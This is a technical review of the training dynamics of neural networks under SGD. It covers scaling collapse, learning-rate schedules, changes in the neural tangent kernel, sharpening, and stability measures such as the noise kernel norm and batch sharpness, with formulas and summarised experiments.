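In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on CIFAR-5M images and on chess games, and smaller networks on a synthetic regression task. They estimated how long each model should train to make the best use of its computing budget. Then they subtracted a fitted irreducible loss from each loss curve and rescaled the curve so that both the computation and the remaining loss equalled 1 at the end of training. The rescaled curves for all model sizes nearly coincided.

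Ordinary scaling laws can explain this collapse. Suppose that the reducible loss is t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) after t units of data for a model with p parameters. For a fixed budget proportional to tp, this loss is lowest when μt^(−μ) = νp^(−ν). The two terms then have the same ratio at the end of every run, and p cancels from the rescaled curve. The collapse is sensitive to this balance. In the chess experiment, raising the exponent that relates data to model size from 1.02 to 1.2 visibly disrupted the collapse, though the final losses changed little.

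When the learning rate fell to zero, the loss curves of models of different sizes differed less than curves from different random seeds, in some cases for the last half of training. Dividing each curve by its own final loss removes the fluctuations that persist to the end of the run, and a low learning rate adds few new ones.

Qiu and colleagues use a quadratic loss to predict the effect of a learning-rate schedule. If the learning rate η changes slowly, gradient noise of variance s keeps the squared parameter error in a mode with curvature λ near ηs/(2λ). The extra loss in that mode is λ/2 times the squared error, or ηs/4, which does not depend on λ. Summed over all modes, the extra loss is η/4 times the total variance of the gradient noise. On CIFAR-5M, they predicted the loss curves for other schedules from the curve of a constant-rate run, using one fitted coefficient. A value of 0.21,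 close to the theoretical 0.25, worked across schedules, model sizes and training lengths.

The prediction also requires measuring the gradient noise during the run whose loss it predicts, so it is more useful for explaining a loss curve than for forecasting one. The networks were trained with Adam, which the calculation handles by rescaling the gradients. Qiu and colleagues could not explain why the noise was proportional to the reducible loss alone, when in the linear model with noisy targets it is proportional to the total loss.

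A functional scaling law fitted to one learning-rate schedule can predict the loss under others. Li and colleagues trained language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They fitted their formula to a run with the 8-1-1 schedule, which divides the learning rate by √10 after 80% of training and again after 90%. The formula then closely predicted the loss curves for WSD and for a cosine-shaped decay. They also fitted it to a different 1-billion-parameter model and computed the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. This schedule resembled WSD, but its final learning rate was well below the usual tenth of the peak. In a new training run, it beat all three standard schedules.

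Wang, Liu and Chen also varied the batch size, in language models with 124 and 300 million parameters trained with plain SGD, as in the theory. They compared runs that had different learning rates and batch sizes but the same path of B/η. The loss curves differed when plotted against the number of steps but nearly coincided when plotted against accumulated learning rate. A formula fitted to an 8-1-1 run again predicted the loss of a WSD run without refitting.

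Bordelon and Mori tested how the best initial learning rate changes with training length. For an image classifier trained with SGD on CIFAR-5M, the best initial rate stayed about constant when the rate decayed during the run, as in the hard phase. For a language model with 125 million parameters, it fell with longer training even under a decaying schedule, as in the easy phase. They did not measure either network's spectrum to predict its phase, and they trained the language model with Adam, which their theory does not cover.

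| Test | Fitted or measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | irreducible loss, training lengths, one noise coefficient, gradient noise of each run | loss curves under other schedules |
| Li and colleagues | exponents and constants, from one 8-1-1 run per model | cosine and WSD curves; a better schedule |
| Wang, Liu and Chen | exponents and constants, from an 8-1-1 run | a WSD curve; equal loss for equal B/η paths |
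| Bordelon and Mori | best learning rate for each training length | two possible patterns, but not which network shows which |

The successful forecasts support the general form of the law, with accumulated learning rate as time and a fading memory of noise, but they do not show that the exponents come from a fixed kernel, because the exponents were fitted to the loss curves. On two text datasets, Wang, Liu and Chen fitted an exponent close to 1 for the fading of noise and one below 1 for noise-free progress. If these exponents equal 2 − 1/b and (a − 1)/b, then b is close to 1 and a is probably larger, which is the easy phase. This agrees with what Bordelon and Mori saw in their language model, but a direct test would have to measure a and b from the network's kernel and use them to predict the loss curve.

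## Why the kernel of a deep network does not stay fixed

To apply these results to a deep network, one can linearise the network at its current parameters and treat its eNTK as the constant matrix Θ. This works only under four conditions:

- the kernel stays nearly constant over the period of interest;
- its eigenvectors are delocalised;
- the loss is the squared error;
- the optimiser is plain SGD, or a method such as momentum whose steps are also linear in the residuals.

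How long the kernel must stay constant depends on the eigenmode. Each step multiplies the existing sampling noise in a mode by (1 − ηλ)², so that noise halves in about 3 steps if ηλ = 0.1 and in about 350 steps if ηλ = 0.001. A slowly changing kernel may therefore be effectively constant for the fast modes but not for the slow ones.

If the eigenvectors are localised, the high-dimensional formula overestimates the stochastic edge. The conditions on the loss and the optimiser can fail even if the Jacobian J never changes.

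### Losses other than the squared error

Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i as a function of the output f_i. With a constant kernel, the SGD step becomes

f ← f − η(D/B) Θ P_t ℓ′(f),

where ℓ′(f) is the vector of derivatives ℓ_i′(f_i). For the squared error this vector is z. For other losses it is generally a non-linear function of the outputs, so the equations for the mean and covariance do not close, as in the earlier example with a quartic loss.

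Agarwala and Pennington recover a linear rule by expanding the loss around a minimum. Suppose each example has one output, and let W be the diagonal matrix of second derivatives ℓ_i″ at the minimum. Near the minimum, the errors multiplied by W^(1/2) follow the usual update rule with W^(1/2)ΘW^(1/2) in place of Θ, so the eigenvalues of this matrix determine K. The expansion may be inaccurate far from the minimum. Delocalisation is also less certain, because cross-entropy can create correlations between examples of the same class.

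Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, may have no minimum to expand around. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. With two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the log-odds of the correct class. The derivative, −1/(1 + e^f), is never zero, so training keeps raising f, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The parameters therefore keep moving, and even a very wide network eventually leaves the region where its linearisation is accurate.

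Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, credit this observation to a 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues. They prove that either penalizing the squared distance from the initial parameters or giving every class a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, is enough to prevent the problem. If the target probability of the correct class is 0.9 in the two-class example, the loss has a minimum at f = ln 9, about 2.2.

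With either change, the predictions of a network of width n stay within order 1/√n of those of its linearisation, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers continuous gradient flow, not SGD. It restores the constant kernel, but the update is still non-linear in the outputs, so the exact recursion for the expected loss does not hold.

### Adaptive optimisers

Adam divides the step of each parameter by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Without its momentum, the residuals of a linear model would follow

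z ← z − (η/B) J R_t Jᵀ P_t z,

where R_t is a diagonal matrix of these rescaling factors. The matrix J R_t Jᵀ/D takes the place of the eNTK and changes during training even if J is constant.

R_t also depends on the residuals. If all past and present residuals were twice as large, the gradients would double, the entries of R_t would halve, and the step would stay the same size, whereas under a linear rule it would double. But while R_t barely changes, it acts as a fixed rescaling of the parameters, and the linear analysis applies with the kernel JRJᵀ/D.

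### How much the kernel changes in practice

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, measured the eNTK before and after training. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks to distinguish airplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. They used squared error and full-batch gradient descent, with an initial ηλ_max of 1, half the deterministic edge. Therefore, neither the loss nor the optimiser can explain a departure from the linear model.

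Kernel rotation and relative change both measure how much two kernel matrices differ. Kernel rotation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the matrices, treated as vectors, so it ignores changes in overall size. Relative change is the norm of the difference between the matrices divided by the norm of the first, so it also includes rescaling.

Wide, shallow, fully connected networks with moderate or large initial weights came close to the linear model, since their kernels barely changed. The kernels of wide, shallow convolutional networks also rotated little, but their relative change was of order 1, so they changed mainly in size. A change in size alone can invalidate a stability prediction. If a kernel doubles in size, every ηλ doubles, and a run that began at ηλ_max = 1 reaches the deterministic edge.

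Rotation generally increased with the ratio of depth to width, even with small initial weights, for which the kernel hardly varied between random initialisations. In convolutional networks with 256 channels per layer, greater depth raised the rotation about tenfold, while the variation between initialisations stayed nearly the same. A kernel that varies little between initialisations can therefore still change a great deal during training.

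Several studies found that most of the kernel's change comes early in training. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) reports that Fort and colleagues found in 2020 that the kernel changes quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the data) and much more slowly afterwards. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) followed the kernel of a vision transformer on ten training points for 800 epochs. Most of the change came in the first 50 epochs, and the kernel looked almost unchanged from epoch 219 onwards. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) studied networks that represent a signal with learnable grids. It found that the kernel's eigenvalues were very different at the start and end of training, but that the kernel was roughly constant in the second half.

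A linear model built after this early phase should therefore be more accurate than one built at initialisation. But these comparisons reveal little about slow modes. If a kernel has eigenvalues of 100 and 1 and the smaller one doubles, the kernel rotates by only 0.00005, even though the slow mode learns twice as fast. A kernel computed on ten points also cannot show the small eigenvalues of a kernel computed on thousands.

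The eigenvectors change as well. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) measured how much of the target vector y lies along each eigenvector. In gradient descent, larger learning rates shifted more of y towards the leading eigenvectors, often in sudden jumps while the largest Hessian eigenvalue was falling. This shift makes the target easier to learn than it would be with the initial kernel, because more of the error lies in fast modes. It may also make the leading eigenvectors more delocalised. If the targets are all 1 or −1, the entries of y have equal magnitude, so an eigenvector aligned with y is spread evenly over the examples.

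### The quadratic regression model

The simplest model with a changing kernel keeps one more term of the Taylor expansion. With θ measured from the starting point, the residuals are

z(θ) = z₀ + J₀θ + ½Q(θ, θ).

For each example i, the curvature tensor Q contains a symmetric P × P matrix Q_i of second derivatives, and entry i of Q(a, b) is aᵀQ_i b. Differentiating gives the Jacobian J = J₀ + Q(θ, ·), which now changes with the parameters θ.

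Let a = JᵀP_t z be the sum of the sampled gradients, so that an SGD step changes θ by −(η/B)a. Inserting this into the expressions for z and J gives

z ← z − (η/B) Ja + (η²/2B²) Q(a, a)

J ← J − (η/B) Q(a, ·).

The term −(η/B)Ja is the familiar −η(D/B)ΘP_t z, and the term with Q(a, a) corrects for the change in the gradients during the step. Since Q is fixed, the two equations together determine how z and J evolve. If Q = 0, J is constant and the equations reduce to the linear model. Otherwise the updates contain products of z and J, so the equations for their averages do not close.

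### Progressive sharpening

In a linear model the eigenvalues of Θ never change, so it cannot show progressive sharpening, the growth of the largest curvature eigenvalues early in the training of a neural network. A quadratic model with two parameters and one example can. Let the output be f = uv and the target 1. The residual is z = uv − 1 and the kernel is a single number, λ = u² + v². Under gradient flow, u changes at the rate −zv and v at the rate −zu, so λ changes at the rate

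dλ/dt = −4zuv.

While uv lies between 0 and 1, z is negative and the kernel grows. Training raises λ from 0.5 to 2 if it starts at u = v = 0.5, and lowers λ from 4.5 to 2 if it starts at u = v = 1.5. In the first case the parameters have to grow to reach the target, and larger parameters make the output more sensitive to further changes in them.

At η = 1.5, a linear model built at u = v = 0.5 has ηλ = 0.75, so it wrongly predicts that gradient descent will converge. λ is at least 2 wherever uv = 1, so ηλ is at least 3 at every solution, and gradient descent cannot settle at any of them unless it lands on one exactly.

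Sharpening does not require a special architecture. Agarwala and colleagues draw z, J and Q at random, independently and with mean zero, and let D and P grow in proportion. At the start of gradient flow, the expected rate of change of the largest eigenvalue is zero, but its expected second derivative is positive and proportional to the variance of the residuals. The first change in J has no preferred direction, but it changes the gradient, and on average the new gradient moves J further in the same direction.

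Sharpening need not end in divergence either. In a non-linear model, the growing oscillation above the deterministic edge can push the parameters towards regions of lower curvature. Let s² be the squared amplitude of this oscillation, S the rate at which λ_max would grow under gradient flow, and g the squared length of the gradient of λ_max with respect to the parameters. To leading order, *Stochastic learning flow* derives

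ds²/dt = λ_max(ηλ_max − 2)s²

dλ_max/dt = S − gs²/2,

with time measured as accumulated learning rate. Both rates are zero at λ_max = 2/η and s² = 2S/g, so sharpening and oscillation can balance at the edge. In a linear model S and g are zero, and nothing stops the oscillation from growing.

Agarwala and colleagues prove that a quadratic model can end training near the edge. They study a model with a single output, a target of zero, and a curvature matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −ε. If ε is small enough, then for a range of starting points and learning rates the final ηλ_max is below 2 by an amount of order ε. They calculate that it is about 2 − ε/2.

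### Conservative sharpening

In earlier experiments on neural networks, progressive sharpening weakened as the batch size fell. Agarwala and Pennington call this conservative sharpening and use the quadratic regression model to look for its cause.

Let σ_α be a singular value of the initial Jacobian, with left and right singular vectors w_α and v_α. The vector w_α is also an eigenvector of the eNTK, with eigenvalue λ_α = σ_α²/D. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

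- The initial residuals are independent, with mean zero and variance V_z.
- The curvature of the output combination w_αᵀf is a random symmetric matrix M_α, whose entries have mean zero and variance V(σ_α). The function V never decreases, so modes with large eigenvalues can have more curvature, as previous work on networks had found.
- The residuals, the Jacobian and the curvature are independent of one another.

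To follow the eigenvalues, they keep the initial singular vectors fixed and track

λ̂_α = w_αᵀJJᵀw_α and σ̂_α = w_αᵀJv_α.

These approximate D times the kernel's eigenvalue and the singular value, provided that the singular vectors change slowly.

The first result concerns the change in λ̂_α over one step. Apart from terms of order 1/D, its average is

η² P V_z V(σ_α) tr(Θ)/B.

The step adds −(η/B)M_α a to Jᵀw_α. This vector points in a random direction, so on average it increases the squared length of Jᵀw_α by its own squared length. Smaller batches make the added vector longer because their gradients are noisier. At the same learning rate, a batch of 5 out of 100 examples therefore raises λ̂_α 20 times as much in the first step as the full dataset does.

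The second result concerns the second difference of σ̂_α, meaning its change in the second step minus its change in the first. Apart from terms of order η⁴, its average is

d₂(η) − η³ σ_α³ P V_z V(σ_α)/(BD²),

where d₂(η) is the value for full-batch training. The subtracted term is larger for small batches and grows with the cube of the singular value. (It should vanish at B = D, which requires 1/B − 1/D in place of 1/B. For small batches the difference is minor.)

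Working out d₂ shows when the growth starts to slow. For large P, the average second difference is

(η²/D²) σ_α P V_z V(σ_α) × (1 − ηλ_α/β).

The growth of σ̂_α accelerates if ηλ_α is below the batch fraction β and decelerates if it is above β. The table gives the last factor for the earlier Gaussian spectrum with D = 100, P = 120 and η = 0.05. This η is below the stochastic edge for all three batch sizes.

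| Eigenvalue | B = 100 | B = 20 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 (lower end) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1.2 (mean) | 0.94 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 4.39 (upper end) | 0.78 | −0.10 | −3.39 |

Small batches thus hardly affect the smallest eigenvalues but strongly suppress the largest. This could explain why small-batch training stays away from the deterministic edge, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue, but still approaches the stochastic edge, which depends on all of them.

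Agarwala and Pennington simulated the quadratic model with D = 400 and P = 600, averaging over 30 random draws. The first difference rose in proportion to 1/B and the second difference fell, as predicted. The formulas fitted better when all modes had equal curvature, V(σ) = 1, than when the curvature variance grew with σ. Both effects were stronger when the variance grew with σ. In longer simulations, small batches made the largest eigenvalue grow faster at first but level off sooner.

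The theorem covers only the first two steps of a random model. In a trained network, the residuals, the Jacobian and the curvature all depend on the same data and training history, so the independence assumption fails.

### Non-linear models that can still be solved

Some models with a non-quadratic loss or a changing kernel still have closed equations, but these need stronger assumptions about the data or the noise.

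*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) studies one-pass SGD on generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and on multi-index models, whose output is a non-linear function of a few linear projections of the input. The data are Gaussian, so the projections of a fresh input onto the model's parameters and onto the true parameters are jointly Gaussian, whatever the current parameters are. The covariance of these projections therefore determines the average of any function of them, and there is no need to track an endless chain of higher moments.

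The result is a system of ordinary differential equations for each eigenmode of the input covariance. As in the linear model, each mode has a progress term and a noise term. The noise term depends on a quantity shared by all modes, which here is the average squared derivative of the loss. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, two changing numbers are enough to describe logistic regression: the squared length of the parameter vector and its inner product with the true parameter vector.

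For inputs of dimension d, the loss of a single run stays within order d^(−ε) of the predicted curve for any ε below 1/2, with overwhelming probability. This holds over any fixed multiple of d steps, as long as the parameters remain bounded. In simulations of logistic regression with d between 100 and 6,400, runs got closer to the prediction as d grew. The proof does not cover multi-pass SGD, because reusing examples makes the parameters depend on them, and the projections of a training example are then no longer simply Gaussian.

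García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove a similar result for a model whose features change. A diagonal linear network multiplies each input coordinate x_i by a product of two parameters, u_i v_i, so each coordinate behaves like the two-parameter model above. Its kernel for inputs x and x′ is proportional to

Σ_i (u_i² + v_i²) x_i x_i′,

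and training changes the weight of each feature. The equations are harder to close than in a generalised linear model, because the step is non-linear in each pair of parameters. The solution is a partial differential equation that includes integrals. For one-pass SGD on Gaussian data with uncorrelated coordinates, it predicts both the loss and the trace of the Hessian, even at large learning rates. In some of their simulations, the loss rose sharply while the curvature fell, which a linear model cannot reproduce because its Hessian is constant.

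Deep linear networks, which multiply several full weight matrices together, also have a changing kernel. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, train them to reproduce a target matrix. The network learns each singular value s of this matrix as a separate mode with amplitude w. Without noise, a network with two layers follows

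dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

The factor 2w acts as the kernel's eigenvalue for the mode and grows as the network learns. For s = 1 and an initial w of 0.01, the mode is half learned after 2.3 units of time. If the kernel were frozen at its initial value of 0.02, reaching that point would take 34 units.

SGD adds noise to each mode. With L layers and no noise in the targets, its variance per unit of time is

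(2η/B) L² (s − w)² w^(4(L−1)/L).

In a model with a frozen kernel, the noise depends only on the remaining error and is strongest at the start. Here it is weak at first because w is small, peaks when the mode is half learned for L = 2 and 60% learned for L = 4, and then fades. Corlouer and colleagues derive this formula for fresh Gaussian data, assuming that the layers stay balanced in size and that different modes do not mix. Experiments that only partly met the last two assumptions showed the same pattern. But the formula comes from a stochastic differential equation for small learning rates, so it has no deterministic edge. Its timing can also be far off. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulated equation took 30.

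*Stochastic learning flow* keeps the steps finite and applies to general architectures and update rules. It follows the mean m and the covariance C of the parameters over many runs from the same starting point. For SGD, the mean moves down an effective loss,

L(m) + ½ tr(C H(m)),

where H is the Hessian. If the curvature varies, the added term pushes the mean towards flatter regions. For a quadratic loss, H is constant and the push disappears.

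For other losses, the equations for m and C involve higher moments, so the paper closes them by assuming that the parameters have a nearly Gaussian distribution. The earlier quartic loss shows how such a closure works. There the new mean of z² depends on the means of z⁴ and z⁶. If z is Gaussian with mean zero and variance q, these are 3q² and 15q³, so the rule z ← z − ηz³ gives

q ← q − 6ηq² + 15η²q³.

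This equation is closed but only approximate, because z does not stay Gaussian after a non-linear step. *Stochastic learning flow* also drops terms of order C², which requires the fluctuations to be small.

The approximation worked well at moderate noise levels. In a two-layer linear network with eight parameters, it predicted the average loss of 800 runs much better than gradient flow did at large learning rates and small batch sizes. It overestimated the peaks in the covariance, and the error grew as the distribution became less Gaussian. In a small non-linear network trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, it predicted the total variance of the parameters over 200 steps to within 10% at low and intermediate noise levels.

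With very small batches, the distribution of the loss across runs developed heavy tails and the predictions failed. As in the earlier one-parameter model, a few rare runs can then dominate the covariance, and even hundreds of runs are too few to measure it reliably.

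## Tests of the stability predictions in neural networks

At any point in training, one can compute the noise kernel norm K of a linear model with the network's current kernel. If sampling noise limits the training of real networks, their behaviour should change when K reaches about 1. Agarwala and Pennington looked for this change in networks ranging from a small digit classifier to image models trained on ImageNet.

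### K in a small network

The digit classifier had two hidden layers of 256 units. Agarwala and Pennington trained it with plain SGD and squared error on 2,500 MNIST images, with targets of 1 for odd digits and −1 for even ones. The 2,500 × 2,500 kernel was small enough to diagonalise many times during a run, so they could compute K with the actual coupling matrix. Finding the exact stochastic edge would have required computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with 6.25 million rows.

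At batch size 1, the outcome depended on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | K | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low | stays well below 1 | falls smoothly but slowly |
| Intermediate | rises above 1, then settles below it | falls quickly |
| High | stays above 1 for a long time | falls slowly |

At still higher rates the loss diverged.

In a linear model, K could not fall back below 1 at a constant learning rate. In the network, some feedback shrinks the kernel while K is too high. K falls back below 1 once, over many steps, whereas at the deterministic edge of stability the largest eigenvalue keeps oscillating around 2/η.

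After 480 passes through the data, K lay between 0.7 and 0.9 over a wide range of learning rates. For small batches, K depended mainly on η/B, as in the linear model. The runs with the lowest final loss had a K of about 0.6 to 0.8. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel predicted the final loss poorly, even when multiplied by the learning rate. This eigenvalue settled at 2/η in large-batch runs, but small-batch runs diverged at the learning rates needed to reach that limit.

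### Estimating K from a trace

For ten outputs on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the kernel has 500,000 rows, and diagonalising it repeatedly is impractical. Agarwala and Pennington therefore used the trace estimate, which needs only the squared lengths of the output gradients. With the momentum-adjusted learning rate η/(1 − Δ), the estimate becomes

K ≈ η tr(Θ)/(2(1 − Δ)B),

or 5η tr(Θ)/B for the usual Δ = 0.9.

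In the MNIST network, this kind of estimate was always too low, especially when K was near 1. The derivation also treats the outputs in a batch as separate random draws, but a real batch includes all ten outputs of each image, so the estimate ignores correlations among them. The trace of the full Hessian is a poor substitute. In these experiments the penalty on large weights dominated it, and without the penalty the trace varied wildly because of the second-derivative term that the kernel leaves out.

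One set of experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared error, momentum and a cosine learning-rate schedule. The estimated K rose quickly, stayed level for much of training and fell at the end as the schedule lowered the learning rate. It remained of order 1 across a 100-fold range of initial learning rates. At batch size 128, the runs with the lowest test errors had a median estimated K between 0.4 and 0.8. When K stayed near 1, the test error improved slowly until the schedule reduced K. The deterministic edge cannot explain this pattern. Momentum of 0.9 raises that edge from ηλ_max = 2 to 3.8, and ηλ_max stayed below 2 in every run except the one with the largest learning rate.

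An MLP-Mixer, an image model built from fully connected layers, gave similar results. Across a 128-fold range of learning rates, the typical K varied only about threefold, between 0.3 and 1, and ηλ_max reached only about 1 at the largest rate. Intermediate values of K again gave the best performance.

The results were weaker for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with cross-entropy. Here the kernel has to include the curvature of the loss, so its trace equals that of the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian without second derivatives of the outputs. One can estimate this trace by drawing labels from the model's predicted probabilities and measuring the resulting gradients. The estimated K again varied much less than the learning rate, and training was inefficient when K was below about 0.5. But training became unstable only when K was near 2, slightly below 2 for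 ResNet-50 and slightly above it for the transformer.

The trace estimate is usually too low, which should shift this threshold in the opposite direction, to a value below 1. So some other assumption must fail. One candidate is the expansion of the loss around a minimum, since the measurements use the curvature at the current parameters.

### Does K determine how well training goes?

These experiments changed K mainly by changing the learning rate. Training is slow at very low rates and unstable at very high ones, so any quantity that grows with the learning rate would have an intermediate best value. It is more informative that the best range of K is similar in different networks and close to what the linear model suggests. For small batches at a constant learning rate, the area under the linear model's loss curve is proportional to 1/(K(1 − K)). This area is at most about 56% above its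 minimum for any K between 0.4 and 0.8.

The narrow range of K is also evidence of feedback. If K changes threefold while the learning rate changes 128-fold, the trace of the kernel must change about 40-fold in the opposite direction. But this feedback could come from normalisation rather than the stochastic edge. In a layer followed by normalisation, large steps make the weights grow, and larger weights shrink the gradients without changing the outputs. Both CIFAR-10 networks contain normalisation layers. The fully connected MNIST network is described without any, so K's return from above 1 in that network is better evidence for a link with stability.

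The final values are also hard to interpret causally, because the kernel at the end of a run depends on how training went. A more direct test would adjust the learning rate during training to hold K at several chosen values. Agarwala and Pennington suggest using K to choose step sizes but do not try it.

### Batch sharpness

Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed a different measure of stability in 2024, which *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* extends to momentum. For a mini-batch with gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, the ratio

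g_Bᵀ H_B g_B / |g_B|²

is the curvature of the batch's loss along the direction in which SGD is about to move. Batch sharpness is the average of this ratio over all possible batches. If the batch's loss is quadratic along that direction, a step at curvature 2/η leaves it unchanged.

Andreyev and Beneventano found that during training with plain SGD, batch sharpness rises early and then stays near 2/η, while the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian settles at a lower value. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. They also proved that, on a local quadratic approximation of the loss, training is unstable if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a fixed margin. This condition is sufficient for instability but not necessary.

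A quantity can level off for reasons unrelated to stability. Restarting training from a saved point with slightly changed settings tests whether stability is the cause. If training is at a stability limit, a small destabilising change should make the loss spike, after which the run settles at a new level. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports such tests with momentum on an 8,000-image subset of CIFAR-10. Starting from B = 16, η = 0.004 and Δ = 0.9, raising Δ to 0.95, raising η to 0.0067 or reducing the batch size each caused a spike. The opposite changes let batch sharpness grow again.

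With momentum, batch sharpness settles at about 2(1 − Δ)/η for small batches and 2(1 + Δ)/η for large ones, with a broad transition between them. Momentum therefore lowers the limit on curvature for small batches and raises it for large ones. At B = 4, a run with η = 0.001 and Δ = 0.9 reached about the same largest eigenvalue as plain SGD with η = 0.01, although the parameters followed different paths. With Nesterov momentum, the transition to large-batch behaviour came at a batch size almost ten times smaller.

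The restarts are strong evidence that the largest eigenvalue is not the limiting quantity, because a change in batch size can trigger a spike even though it leaves the full Hessian unchanged at that moment. They do not rule out K as the limiting quantity, because all three destabilising changes raise its trace estimate. The change in momentum doubles the estimate, the change in learning rate raises it by two thirds, and a smaller batch raises it in inverse proportion to B.

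The evidence comes from image classifiers no larger than ResNet-18, trained with squared error on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For momentum, the paper shows that small-batch training has approximately the same mean-square stability condition as plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − Δ), then relies on the theorem linking batch sharpness to divergence for plain SGD. No theorem establishes that link directly for momentum.

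### Where K and batch sharpness differ

At batch size 1, the two measures are almost the same. In a linear model with squared loss, the gradient on example i is z_i x_i and the Hessian is x_i x_iᵀ, so the ratio above is |x_i|² regardless of the residual, and its average over the examples is tr(Θ). Batch sharpness therefore equals 2/η exactly when the trace estimate of K equals 1. With momentum, the small-batch level 2(1 − Δ)/η corresponds to a momentum-adjusted estimate of 1.

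For larger batches, the average batch sharpness depends on the residuals. It is (P + B − 1)/B if the residuals are independent of the features and the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The table compares the learning rates at which each measure reaches its limit in the earlier example with D = 100 and P = 120.

| Batch size | K = 1 | Batch sharpness = 2/η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0165 | 0.0167 |
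| 5 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 20 | 0.276 | 0.288 |
| 50 | 0.455 | 0.592 |

The rate of 0.592 lies well above the deterministic edge of 0.456. Random residuals spread the gradient over many modes, and batch sharpness measures the curvature only along the gradient. In full-batch training with η = 0.5, batch sharpness starts at about 2.2, below 2/η = 4, although the top mode is already unstable. As that mode grows, the gradient aligns with it and batch sharpness rises to 4.39. K does not depend on the residuals, but it is zero in full-batch training and so cannot detect this instability.

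Even at batch size 1, K and batch sharpness can give different stability thresholds when the data are uneven. In the earlier one-parameter model with squared features of 2.6 and 0.5, K computed with the actual coupling matrix reaches 1 at the stochastic edge, η = 0.88. Batch sharpness is always 1.55, the average of the two squared features, so it does not reach 2/η until η = 1.29. Between these rates almost every run converges, but rare, very large errors make the expected loss diverge.

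The published measurements also disagree somewhat. At batch size 1, K settled below 1 in the MNIST network. If the second derivatives of the outputs contributed little to the Hessian, batch sharpness should also have settled below 2/η, because the trace estimate never exceeds K, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano's results suggest a value near 2/η. The findings are compatible if sharpening had mostly stopped once the network fitted the 2,500 digits, but Agarwala and Pennington did not measure batch sharpness, so their data cannot resolve the disagreement.

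### Why the largest eigenvalue settles below 2/η

Neither measure alone explains where the largest Hessian eigenvalue settles. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, April 2026) proposes a mechanism that adds sampling noise to the feedback between sharpening and oscillation described earlier.

Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the difference λ_max − 2/η. Let a be the rate at which training would raise λ_max if there were no oscillation, r the squared length of the gradient of λ_max (excluding its component along the top eigenvector), and ζ the gradient noise along that eigenvector, with variance σ². Near the deterministic edge,

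x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y ← y + η(a − rx²/2), on average.

As in the noise-free case, y stops changing on average only when the mean of x² equals 2a/r. But noise adds η²σ² to the mean of x² at every step. To compensate, the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be below 1, so y must be negative. For a small gap this gives

λ_max ≈ 2/η − ησ²r/(4a).

Smaller batches have a larger σ² and so a larger gap. In full-batch training σ² is zero and the gap disappears.

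Liao and colleagues tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. In a fully connected network, the largest eigenvalue settled at 207.8 in full-batch training, 207.4 at B = 1,000 and 190.8 at B = 50. In a convolutional network, it was 202 in full-batch training and 131 at B = 50.

For the fully connected network, the measured gap from the full-batch value scaled as B^(−1.27), compared with a predicted exponent of −1. Sampling without repetition from 5,000 images explains only a small part of the difference, since it steepens the expected exponent to about −1.07 for batches between 50 and 1,000. The measured noise variance had an exponent of −1.21, which suggests that most of the discrepancy comes from the noise.

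The test supports the predicted dependence on batch size better than it supports the predicted size of the gap. The predicted size is sensitive to how one measures a, so the comparison rescales rσ² to match the observed gap at B = 50. The derivation also assumes that a, r and the top eigenvector stay constant while the system settles, and that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated.

The small-gap approximation is poor for the convolutional network, where ηy is about −0.7. The simplified formula, which drops the (ηy)² term, gives a gap below 2/η of only about 45 at the noise level for which the formula with that term gives the observed gap of 69.

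The condition K < 1 also implies a gap between λ_max and 2/η that scales roughly as 1/B. For a model with one output and delocalised eigenvectors, the top mode's contribution to K stays below 1 only if 2 − ηλ_max exceeds about 2/B. At B = 50 and η = 0.01, this keeps λ_max at least about 4 below 2/η, and the other modes lower the limit further. The scaling with batch size therefore cannot by itself distinguish the feedback mechanism from a limit set by K.

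### Cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, crossing a stability limit need not lead to divergence. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, call training stable at a given point if the next step does not raise the loss on average over the choice of batch. In June 2026 they proved that SGD on a linear classifier converges at any learning rate if some classifier separates the classes with a margin γ > 0. Starting from zero, with C classes and feature vectors no longer than 1, the lowest expected loss in the first t steps is at most

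[C − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/B)²] / (γ²ηt).

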